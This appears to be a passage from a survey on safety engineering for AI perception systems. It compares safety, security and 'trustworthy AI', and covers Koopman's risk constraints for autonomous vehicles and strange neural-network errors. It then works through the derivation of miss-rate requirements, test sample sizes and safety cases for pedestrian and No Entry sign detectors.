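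Fearnley and Habli's examples show that people now use "safety" in all these ways, but not necessarily that a single concept has broadened. The baseline definition comes from engineers, while many of the newer uses come from governments, ethicists and AI researchers who may never have adopted it. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing different fields rather than different times. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) describes the concept as both disputed and evolving, which fits either explanation. Counting how often one community used the word in each sense over many years would help to distinguish change over time from differences between fields.

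Fearnley and Habli list benefits as well as drawbacks of widening the concept. A wider concept encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm, and it forces the writers of a safety case to specify which harms they mean, for whom they have reduced them, and why they prioritized some risks over others.

Broad definitions of safety also lead to disputes about what the field is for. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the American workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well.

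Mixing safety with other good properties can hide trade-offs and make it unclear which tests measure safety. Fearnley and Habli take this point from Ren and colleagues, who also warn of "safetywashing", or presenting a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. For example, the maker of a vision system could advertise a higher average detection score as a safety gain, even if the whole improvement came from detecting parked cars far from the road.

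For pedestrian braking, the old definition of safety still covers most of what matters, including the problem of a detector that misses children more often than adults. The meaning of "trustworthy AI" is unlikely to have broadened over time as that of "safety" has, because the EU guidelines included privacy, fairness and the environment from the start. But like the broader definition of safety, the term risks hiding trade-offs.

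Bloomfield and Rushby have worked for decades on assurance for critical systems such as aircraft flight control. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they observe that the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for many kinds of harm. They keep the classical distinction between safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system.

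Their view of risk is still broad. They worry about unemployment and public mistrust caused by AI that is only fairly good, and they criticise the interim report from the 2024 Seoul summit for considering too few systems. That report set aside "narrow AI", meaning systems built for a limited task, while acknowledging that it can pose significant risks in many products. This excluded vision systems already in cars, such as pedestrian detectors, even though the umbrella term was broad enough to include human extinction.

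*此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"; Zhao, 2026) shows how Chinese engineers' use of *anquan* for both safety and security could mislead a safety review. Suppose a carmaker's safety case claims that the car can handle every hazardous scenario its engineers have identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the perception software. In SMIRK, the research braking system, raising the detection threshold to nearly 1 would make the car ignore most pedestrians. Reviewers who classify the attack simply as an *anquan* problem might ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not ask for a threat model or evidence that the signature check works.

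Zhao argues that analysing safety and security together requires telling them apart first, because otherwise nobody can say that a security problem has defeated a safety argument. This seems a good reply to the objection that the two are too entangled to separate, which engineers express in the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Zhao's point applies to any document that puts accidents and attacks under one heading, as the EU guidelines do with "technical robustness and safety".

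### Reliability without safety, and safety without reliability

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts assessed the risks of general-purpose AI. The report defines the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe considers this a very old mistake and draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, to explain why.

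High reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A single component can be reliable, but safety depends on the surroundings and on how all the components act together, including the people involved and their working instructions. Components that each work correctly can still combine to cause an accident, and a well-designed system can remain safe despite a component that is often wrong.

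Dobbe's example for "not sufficient" is accurate face recognition used by someone who wants to persecute a group. The example is slightly awkward because many engineers would classify harm by a malicious user as misuse. Better examples come from transport. Koopman and Widen mention a recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software worked as its designers intended. They also describe a robotaxi that detected both halves of an articulated bus but drove into it because its tracking software disregarded the rear half. A perfect detector score would not have prevented that crash.

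Aviation offers broader support. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system meets its safety requirements. Instead, the requirements didn't cover every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Because a sensor did fail, the crashes don't show that an aircraft with reliable components can crash, but they do show that software can meet its specification and still contribute to a disaster.

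Dobbe illustrates "not necessary" with weather forecasts in aviation. AI forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots get real-time measurements and are trained to handle sudden changes, so a bad forecast rarely endangers the flight.

A similar argument works for pedestrian detection, where repeated images can make up for an unreliable detector, but only if its errors vary from one image to the next. At 70 km/h, a pedestrian who comes into view early gives SMIRK about 27 images to spare. If the detector misses the pedestrian in four images out of ten and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 27 is 0.4 to the power of 27, or about one in 55 billion. But if the misses have a constant cause, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, the extra images add little, and the chance of hitting the pedestrian could be close to 40 percent.

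On this argument, no particular component has to be highly reliable as long as the arrangement as a whole reliably prevents harm. In the weather example, the measurements and the pilots provide that reliability. A carmaker still has to attend to its detector's miss rate, particularly when the camera is the only part of the car that can recognise a person.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the American aviation authority certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Engineers still expect well-made software, as they expect good metal in a wing, but neither makes an aircraft safe on its own. Robustness, in the sense used in lists of trustworthy properties, is the same kind of quality. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much discussion of AI software assurance concerns such general qualities and lacks a full analysis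 of the hazards in a specific setting.

Not all the official lists make the mistake Dobbe describes. The EU guidelines, which put technical robustness and safety under a single heading, are more prone to it than NIST's list, which names safety separately. But NIST's list can still mislead a reader who assumes that a component that scores well on six of the seven characteristics must be nearly safe.

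Dobbe also objects to passing responsibility to users. Once developers know that a system malfunctions in certain situations, the malfunction is foreseeable to them, even if lay users could not foresee it, and the developers should prevent the harm. SMIRK's designers instead relied on the driver to brake for a pedestrian the system missed.

### Guarding a component that nobody fully understands

If safety belongs to the whole system, engineers might not need to make the AI itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) develop this idea in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that engineers can rely on a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, which is not feasible for machine learning. Engineers should therefore rely on the learned parts as little as possible and guard them with simpler, well-understood components. Bloomfield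 and Rushby contrast this with a "trustworthy" perspective, which tries to provide assurance for the learned parts themselves. This is one of the few places where safety engineers criticise trustworthy AI by name, and they object to the strategy rather than the term.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a tendency for assurance to move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and calls this the opposite of what is needed. In the traditional process it describes, engineers describe the environment, say what the system must do in it, look for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that they cover all the hazards. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that it meets the requirements, and write an assurance case for the whole. A neural network mainly disrupts specification and verification, because nobody knows in enough detail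 how it works in a particular instance. The earlier steps are still possible for a braking system, because its designers know it will be in a car on a road, but they are much harder for a general-purpose model.

Guards work well when a simple measurement can reveal danger. In a nuclear plant, a protection system can monitor temperature and pressure and shut the reactor down at fixed limits without modelling the whole core. On a road, a guard must often detect a person, and recognising people is the task engineers needed machine learning for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings to act safely, but that its learned perception system builds this model and, on the dependability view, nobody can assure the model's accuracy.

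SMIRK's radar illustrates the limits of a guard. It detects objects without the camera, but it can't tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone. If it could trigger the brakes alone, the car would brake for more of the pedestrians in its path and also for many more harmless objects, which is itself a hazard. For pedestrian detection, then, engineers probably need guards wherever a simple sensor will do and direct evidence about the detector for everything else. The properties on the trustworthy AI lists still have a role, but a smaller one than the lists suggest.

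### When fewer deaths are not enough

The standard so far has been the engineers' own definition of safety. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks this definition is also too narrow. Companies often argue that a vehicle is safe if it causes no more harm per mile than human drivers, which specialists call a positive risk balance. Koopman tests this argument with a thought experiment in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*.

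Koopman argues that safety must include more than a reduction in net risk. Suppose that every car in the United States became autonomous tomorrow and annual road deaths fell from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims were children on marked crossings in school zones, each killed by a speeding car that had run a red light. Koopman expects that almost nobody would accept this, even though far fewer people would die.

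An obvious objection is that he has shown something about public opinion rather than safety, but ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, already ties the two together. Koopman and Widen quote its definition, under which a risk is unreasonable if society's valid moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. A carmaker that follows the standard therefore can't dismiss moral objections as irrelevant to safety. One could also argue that this definition already covers the school crossings, so nobody needs a new one. Koopman and Widen answer that companies have a strong incentive to read a definition in whichever way makes compliance cheapest, so a standard should state its requirements explicitly.

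The harder objection is that the cars in Koopman's version of the thought experiment would reduce deaths by 30,000 a year. Engineers could presumably stop the cars from running red lights and save the children as well. If they couldn't, banning the cars would save most of those children, but total deaths would go back up to about 40,000 a year. Koopman acknowledges in a footnote that acceptance may have to start with vehicles that save somewhat fewer lives but meet other conditions. Whether that is right depends on how much weight one gives to who dies and how, which engineering cannot settle.

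His other example is closer to pedestrian detection. It supposes that passengers in robotaxis face no risk, while the risk to pedestrians triples. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads, so about 22,600 would die each year. Total deaths would fall by more than 40 percent, but people who can't afford a robotaxi would face more risk while everyone else became safer. Koopman calls such concentrations "risk hot spots". They may involve a vulnerable group, a type of lawbreaking or a specific design flaw.

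Hot spots can be difficult to identify in real data. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They add that the district is among the busiest in the country for emergency services. More emergencies mean more chances for robotaxis to get in the way, so the count alone doesn't show that they behaved worse there.

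In practice, the other common definition, absence of unreasonable risk, can miss an increase in net risk. American regulators usually order a recall when they can link a pattern of accidents to a particular defect. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle warnings and rely too much on quick reactions, but no single flaw explains the crashes, so there is nothing to recall, even though the streets could become more dangerous than they are now. The school crossings show that a fleet can also be acceptable on net risk but have a defect that warrants a recall.

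Koopman proposes treating safety as a set of constraints, each with a threshold, instead of a single number to minimise, an approach Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Vehicles should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven ones and should avoid crashes about as well as a competent professional driver. They should not shift risk onto an identifiable group, have defects that would justify a recall, break traffic rules without good reason, or drive in ways that would cost a person their licence. They should also follow industry safety standards and not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from trains. A vehicle that fails any one constraint is unacceptable however well it does on the rest, but it doesn't have to be perfect on any of them.

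Koopman's list closely resembles a list of trustworthy AI properties, including a form of fairness. The main difference is that his constraints describe what vehicles do on the road and can be checked against a baseline, usually human drivers. His list gives those affected a say but doesn't specify who sets the thresholds when groups disagree. It is also an example of the outward spread that Fearnley and Habli describe, and it comes from within safety engineering. Critics of "trustworthy AI" therefore can't simply appeal to what safety engineers mean by safety, because safety engineers disagree about it too.

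How much this matters depends on whether there is a driver. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International in 2025 that a focus on net risk can work well when a human driver handles the rest. Drivers fear crashes and legal consequences, don't want to hurt anyone, and mostly follow social norms. Pedestrian braking in an ordinary car can rely on this behavior, but a robotaxi has no driver to provide it.

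### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers reject "trustworthy AI" as a goal, whatever properties the lists contain. Their argument is a dilemma about what trust could mean.

People who trust a friend to look after their car expect the friend to be careful and assume that the friend means well. Some theories hold that trust requires this goodwill, while others hold that it requires reciprocity, so that trusting someone makes them more willing to trust in return. A pedestrian detector has no goodwill and does not trust anyone, so on either kind of theory, trustworthy AI is an incoherent goal.

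In the philosopher Thi Nguyen's theory, which does apply to objects, trust is an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope and concentrates on the rock. If trust means this, encouraging trust in AI is negligent, because the people who build, deploy and regulate AI should never stop questioning it.

The dilemma is persuasive as a warning against encouraging trust, but weaker as an objection to trustworthiness, which concerns whether a system deserves trust. A climber can forget about the rope because the manufacturer has repeatedly tested such ropes to destruction. Similarly, engineers can question a braking system relentlessly so that pedestrians don't have to think about it. Pedestrians have little choice anyway, since they can't inspect the software of an approaching car. Defenders of the dilemma could reply that these pedestrians trust the regulators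 and engineers, not the detector. That may be the better description, but it changes little about what the engineers have to do.

Zanotti and colleagues argue for keeping the notion of trustworthy AI. They answer the charge of incoherence by distinguishing trust in AI systems from trust between people. They say the two share a core, but trust in AI does not require the system to have motives. They also think "reliable" is a poor substitute because it leaves out the ethical choices in how people design and use a system. The first argument addresses half of the dilemma. The second is convincing for hiring software but less so for emergency braking, where an engineer can describe most of the ethical choices as choices about who bears which risk.

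### Strange errors

One can also avoid the dilemma by dropping all the human associations of trust. A model is then trustworthy if people have good reason to believe its outputs, and error rates measure how good that reason is. Critics begin their reply with a medical example.

An oncologist judges 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and a medical AI judges 990 correctly. They disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only error rates count, one should believe the AI.

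When the AI and the oncologist disagree, the AI is more likely to be right, though by less than "99 percent" suggests, because disagreements are not typical cases. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on an average of 59 of the 1,000 patients. The AI will be right in 49.5 of these cases, or 84 percent, and the oncologist in 9.5. If they never make a mistake about the same patient, the AI will be right in 83 percent of disagreements. If the oncologist is also wrong in all ten cases that the AI gets wrong, the figure is 100 percent. Anyone choosing on the numbers alone should side with the AI, but should expect to be wrong up to one time in six.

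The critics object that these numbers measure how often a system makes errors, but not what kind of errors it makes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube, but very occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such a mistake would make people doubt whether Roger's other answers were well founded, even though his score remained excellent. Neural networks make similar mistakes. In 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

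A "strange error" in this sense is an answer that strikes people as wildly wrong and results from something in the input that they would not notice or would consider irrelevant. Strange errors can occur without an attacker. The ImageNet-A dataset, for example, consists of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because networks get them badly wrong.

The oncology example can't illustrate this. Eligibility for chemotherapy is a yes-or-no question, and it isn't clear how a yes-or-no answer could be wildly wrong. A system that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses could more easily be wildly wrong, for example by reporting meningitis when the patient has a brain tumour.

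Safety engineers can also accept most of the criticism without giving up numbers, because their measure of risk has always included the severity of errors as well as how many there are. In the oncology example, the AI's ten mistakes do more total harm than the oncologist's fifty if they are, on average, more than five times as harmful. Engineers therefore have reason to estimate how serious the mistakes are, and the estimate can reverse the ranking of the AI and the oncologist.

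An estimate of severity still assumes that engineers know roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect, and strange errors are hard to foresee because networks don't group things by similarity as people do. A pedestrian detector's answer is nearly always "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", so its errors are strange mostly in when they occur. Drivers who have learned to be careful in fog still can't prepare for a detector that misses a clearly visible person in daylight because of some pattern in the background. A strange miss also suggests that the network relies on features other than those its designers had in mind, so its score on test images may not carry over to new roads.

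To limit strange errors, Humphreys suggested that people should rely on a model only if no input can push its answer more than a fixed distance from the truth, with the distance based on experts' judgments of similarity. Nobody can check every input, so engineers could only report that they had not yet seen a violation. The rule might also exclude an accurate model in favour of one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind. For emergency braking, that could make errors easier to understand but injure more pedestrians.

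The critics also argue that if nobody could have foreseen an error, nobody may be at fault for it, so injured people should be able to get compensation without proving fault. The proposal is sensible, but its premise needs qualifying. Even if nobody can predict a particular strange error, everyone in the field knows that such errors happen. By Dobbe's standard, that makes them foreseeable as a class, and a company that let a detector control the brakes without any protection against them could hardly claim that it had no warning.

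### An umbrella term that engineers accept

Engineers have their own umbrella term, "dependability", which they have used for a group of properties of computer systems since long before the current interest in AI. Zhao includes safety and security in this group, alongside reliability, availability, integrity and maintainability. In the standard taxonomy, which Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published in 2004, reliability means that correct service continues, and availability means that the system is ready to provide it. Safety means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

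The same taxonomy describes dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. This is very close to what "trustworthy" seems to mean in official documents, so engineers who accept the older term can't object to umbrella terms, or to the mention of trust, as such. Dependability works better because each part has its own definition, and often its own methods and evidence. An engineer has to support a claim of safety with a hazard analysis and a claim of security with a threat model, and can't substitute one for the other.

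The separate definitions also help designers see conflicts. A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure gives up availability to avoid a crash, and if it stops in front of a fire station, it creates another danger. Designers can use the terms to describe this problem, but not to decide what to do about it.

"Trustworthy AI" could work in the same way. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020) states that trustworthiness has no generally accepted definition and lets each project choose its own set of aspects, such as functional safety, security, privacy and maintainability. Engineers then follow these aspects through the whole design process and should take special care when combining them. This answers Assaad's complaint, at least within a project, because everyone on the team knows what the word covers. However, two systems described as trustworthy may have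 few properties in common, and a team under pressure could leave out the property it finds hardest to demonstrate. A buyer would therefore need to know which aspects the project chose.

### Claims that evidence can test

This dispute is partly about how words should be used, which no experiment will settle. It also involves predictions about detectors, vehicles and the people who assess them.

If a vehicle with a robust detector crashes for some other reason, that one crash is enough to show that robustness does not ensure safety. It is more useful to know how much safety improves as robustness increases. Researchers can test this by putting detectors of different robustness into the same simulated vehicle and counting the collisions. If the most robust detector always had the fewest collisions, robustness would be a good proxy for safety in that vehicle, and Dobbe's warning would have little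 practical importance there. If ranking the detectors by robustness and by collisions often gave different results, a carmaker that chose its detector by robustness alone would sometimes choose a more dangerous one.

Conflicts between properties can also be measured. According to *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), people typically present the properties as goals that a trustworthy system meets all at once. That expectation would be in doubt if, for example, training a detector to resist attacks made it miss more pedestrians in ordinary images. One such result might only reflect a poor training method. The case for a real conflict would be stronger if the problem persisted across several methods and models, or if someone proved that no method avoids it.

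Testing whether a single label hides these problems is harder because it requires human participants. Researchers could give one group of assessors separate results for two detectors and another group only an overall trustworthiness rating for each, then count how many in each group notice that the higher-rated detector would lead to more pedestrian collisions. Zhao's hypothetical story about the software update makes it plausible that the second group would do worse, but it can't show how often real reviewers would make that mistake.

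## From an aircraft hazard to a required detection rate

Even if safety is a property of the whole system, as Dobbe argues, the people who train a detector still need to know how often it is allowed to be wrong. The official lists of trustworthy AI properties don't give a number, but aviation engineers can derive one by starting from a hazard and working down to the component. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warns the pilots. The example adapts and corrects one by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*.

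### The hazard and its budget

An aircraft that passes a No Entry sign may end up going the wrong way on a one-way taxiway, or on a road. The pilots still have to look for signs themselves, and the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing warning as minor, the category for failures that slightly reduce safety margins and slightly increase the crew's workload. Aviation guidance allows minor failures at an average rate of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour, or once in 1,000 hours. Engineers call such a limit a quantitative safety objective, and it is stricter for failures with worse consequences.

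The rating holds only as long as the pilots keep looking for themselves. If they came to depend on the warning, a missing one would be more serious. A failure would also be more serious if the same detector did more than inform the pilots. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) assigns assurance level D to a version that only informs the pilots, C to one that can trigger automatic braking, and B or A to one that supports fully autonomous taxiing.

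Engineers then divide the limit among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to everything that could cause it. In Pai's tree, the warning can fail because of the cockpit warning system, the controller that triggers the warning, other hardware or the vision component. These parts have no backup, so the warning fails if any of them fails, and its probability of failure is roughly the sum of theirs.

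The overall limit is 4 × 10⁻³ over an average flight of four hours, and the vision component's share is a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average, and halving the share gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this a limit per flight, but the halving makes most sense if the limit applies to each sign. The component would then be allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000.

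Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can be missing while all the equipment is working, because the network didn't recognise the sign. The correction adds the network's own limitations to the analysis, as ISO 21448 does for cars, but it doesn't change the number, since both kinds of failure have the same limit.

### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

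At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. The pilots need three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to decide whether a sign is there. In that time the network processes 12 images.

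These inputs matter as much as the network does. If the pilots braked half as hard, the aircraft would need 86 metres to stop, so even a warning triggered by the first image would come too late. At 20 knots, the system would have more than four seconds. Automatic braking would also gain time, because nobody would have to react, but it would require the stricter assurance level.

### From one image to one sign

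The vision component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails in seven or more. Suppose that the network misses the sign in any one image with probability q, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

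P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are missed. The rest of each term is the probability of one such combination.

The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 12.4 percent. Pai requires q to be at most 10 percent, which means a recall of at least 90 percent. At 10 percent, the formula gives one missed sign in about 20,000, a quarter of the limit. The 2024 study used the Poisson distribution, a simpler approximation, and arrived at a threshold of five detections and a miss rate of up to 19 percent. For those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

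The threshold balances misses against false alarms. If a single detection were enough to confirm a sign, the network could miss it in 49 percent of images and still meet the limit. But a network that wrongly reported a sign in one image in 20 would then raise a false alarm in 46 percent of 12-image sequences. Requiring six detections reduces this to about one in 90,000, again assuming independent errors. Pai's calculation covers only misses, although misses and false alarms share one budget in the fault tree. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

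One of the derived requirements is also hard to apply. Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 18.7 percent per sequence, the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. That allows two misses in 12 images. A network that missed exactly 10 percent of images would meet the main requirement but exceed this ratio in about 11 percent of sequences. The ratio would probably work better as a warning sign than as a limit.

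### How a deterministic network can fail at random

Engineers don't normally assign failure probabilities to software, because a program with an error fails every time it receives the input that triggers it, whereas a worn part may fail at any time. Aviation therefore controls software errors through rigorous development. A trained network that no longer learns is also deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image.

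The randomness comes from the images. Pai defines the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the network gets wrong. If 1,000 different views of a sign were equally likely and the network missed the sign in 100 of them, its failure probability would be 10 percent. This probability also depends on where the network operates, so it can change even if the network stays the same.

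Suppose a network misses signs in 5 percent of images in daylight and 30 percent at dusk. At an airport where one approach in ten happens at dusk, the average miss rate is 7.5 percent, which meets Pai's requirement. At an airport where four in ten happen at dusk, the average is 15 percent, which is too high to meet it.

Even at the first airport, at dusk, the network would miss 3.9 percent of signs in seven or more of the 12 images. Averaged over the whole day, the system would miss about one sign in 260, which is 19 times the limit. The average for single images is satisfactory but hides this problem, because the voting rule corrects occasional misses very well and frequent ones badly.

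One way to deal with this is to replace the single miss rate with a detection probability that depends on the vehicle's state, as Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) do for an emergency braking system in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They also use a range for each probability to allow for limited data. In simulated driving, their safety estimates erred on the cautious side, unlike those of simpler models.

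### When the images fail together

The bigger difficulty is that the misses may all have the same cause, as with SMIRK's repeated images. In the extreme case, all 12 images fail together, so the limit for a single image is the same as the limit for a sign. The network would then need a recall of 99.98 percent instead of 90 percent.

| How the misses occur | Average miss rate per image | Missed signs | Compared with the limit |
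|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter |
| Independently, but more often at dusk | 7.5% | 1 in 260 | 19 times |
| One sign in 1,000 is never detected; other misses are independent | 10% | 1 in 950 | 5 times |
| All 12 images fail together | 10% | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

Signs that the network never detects are perhaps the most worrying case, because a test on single images would hardly reveal them. They add only a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate per image, yet they amount to five times the whole budget.

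The independence assumption also makes strict limits look easy to meet. If the limit for missed signs were a hundred times lower, the formula would still allow the network to miss about 6 percent of images, half as many as before. Few engineers would believe that halving the number of missed images makes a system a hundred times safer.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that the requirements remain valid. His reasons are that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong, and that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction. This isn't convincing for the requirement on single images, because a network can miss exactly 10 percent of images with all the misses on the same signs. However, Pai also says that engineers must test the finished component on realistic, dependent images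 against all the requirements, including the limit for whole signs, and that test would catch the problem. The 90 percent figure is therefore a reasonable target for developers, but meeting it doesn't establish that the system misses few enough signs.

Requiring two networks to agree protects against false signs but makes missed signs more likely. Dmitriev and colleagues built a sign detector with two networks of different designs, which different people trained on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares their outputs and marks the result as invalid if they disagree, so both networks have to find the sign. If each independently missed the sign in 10 percent of images, at least one would miss it in 19 percent, well above Pai's limit of 12.4 percent. To reduce misses, the system would have to accept a detection from either network, which would cause more false alarms.

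### How much testing the target needs

Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent test images. With that many, the probability that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than 1.2 percentage points is at most one in 1,000. This pessimistic bound holds for any distribution of images, and a common approximation would lower it to about 6,800. But if each approach supplied 12 nearly identical images, 26,393 images would represent only about 2,200 independent observations.

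Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a car detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a cut-off. Using the public driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes, they tested whether a cut-off chosen under one condition, such as clear weather, still kept false detections within a limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they treated every frame as independent, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording as one observation.

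To show with an error probability of δ that a failure rate is below α, their formula requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) independent observations with no failures. For a failure-rate limit of 1 percent, they needed 299 recordings to choose a cut-off and 368 more to test it. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings, and KITTI's has 45.

For the No Entry signs, with an error probability of 5 percent, the formula requires about 15,000 independent approaches while taxiing without one missed sign, even though the failure counts as minor. Simulators could supply the approaches, but engineers would then have to show that simulated signs are as hard to detect as real ones.

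### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues made a similar calculation for a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, again with a LiDAR detector. A tracker uses the detector's results to follow objects from one frame to the next, and it loses the stopped car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. The software then treats the road as clear, so the moving car stops braking and may accelerate. In the worst case, a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 seconds. At ten frames per second, that is five more misses, so a crash requires at least 14 consecutive misses.

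These numbers are for one car, whose hardest braking is only 2.86 metres per second squared. A car with stronger brakes could tolerate a longer interruption, so its detector could miss more frames.

A comfortable stop from 40 km/h takes up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues used the binomial formula to calculate how often the detector would miss at least 14 of them, in any order, and assumed that every such case ends in a crash. They estimated the miss rate separately for crowded and uncrowded scenes:

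| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but the margin of error is large because there were only 67 such frames. As a result, crowded scenes account for 89 percent of the calculated risk, although they make up only about 4 percent of the data. More test frames might reduce that figure considerably without any change to the detector.

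Overall, the calculation gives at most one crash in about 10,000 approaches. If there were a stopped car every 500 metres, as Salay and colleagues assume, that would be up to one crash every 5,000 kilometres. No carmaker could accept that rate, but it is an upper bound and probably far above the actual rate for ordinary cars. The tracker has to miss nine frames in a row before anything happens, and if misses were independent and each had a 6.7 percent chance, that would occur in about one approach in a billion.

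The bound may be too low for unusual cars. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses such a car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame, in which case the tracker offers no protection.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the example for a camera detector in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They describe the same nine and five misses, but they multiply the miss rate for single images (23 percent, including a margin for error) directly by the frequency of stopped cars, which effectively treats one missed image as a crash. The result, 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image, would mean a crash about every two kilometres. The detector and images also differ from those of Salay and colleagues, but the comparison suggests how strongly the answer depends on what engineers assume about consecutive misses.

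### What the target covers

Unlike a list of properties, a derivation like Pai's identifies the measure that matters for this hazard, recall on images of No Entry signs, and connects its required value to the aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilots' reaction time. An average score over every kind of airport sign could not replace this measure. Engineers can use the requirement in a safety case and recalculate it if the aircraft taxis faster or the camera's range is shorter.

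The calculation assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign and that nobody has tampered with the images. Pai suggests accounting for robustness later by reserving part of the permitted error for abnormal inputs. This could work for fog or a dirty lens, if engineers can estimate how often they occur. It is harder to apply to an attacker, who chooses an input that makes the network fail, so engineers can infer little about the risk from how often that input occurs in ordinary operation. Unforeseen conditions are also hard to include, since they are missing from both the test images and the estimated probabilities.

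The calculation doesn't include interpretability. Knowing what the missed signs have in common could help engineers find out whether misses are likely to occur together, but a network can meet the target even if nobody understands how it works.

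## Safety cases for vision components

A target such as Pai's limit on missed signs is useful only if someone can show that the finished detector meets it, that the tests resembled real taxiing, and that meeting it makes the hazard acceptably rare. Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For SMIRK, the research braking system, one claim is that the vision component misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. The evidence is its miss rate on test images. The argument is that these images are similar enough to those the camera will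 capture in use for the miss rate to be about the same.

That argument depends on assumptions, for example that the road is clear, that it is daytime, and that the people in the test images look like the people the car will meet. If an assumption is false, the test results are still correct but no longer support the claim.

In older fields such as rail and nuclear power, the safety argument is mostly deductive, but Lee and colleagues note that for AI it relies more on statistics. They write mainly about generative models, but the same is true of a pedestrian detector. They also warn that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's, so the claim has to specify which changes the detector withstands and how well.

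### The six stages of AMLAS

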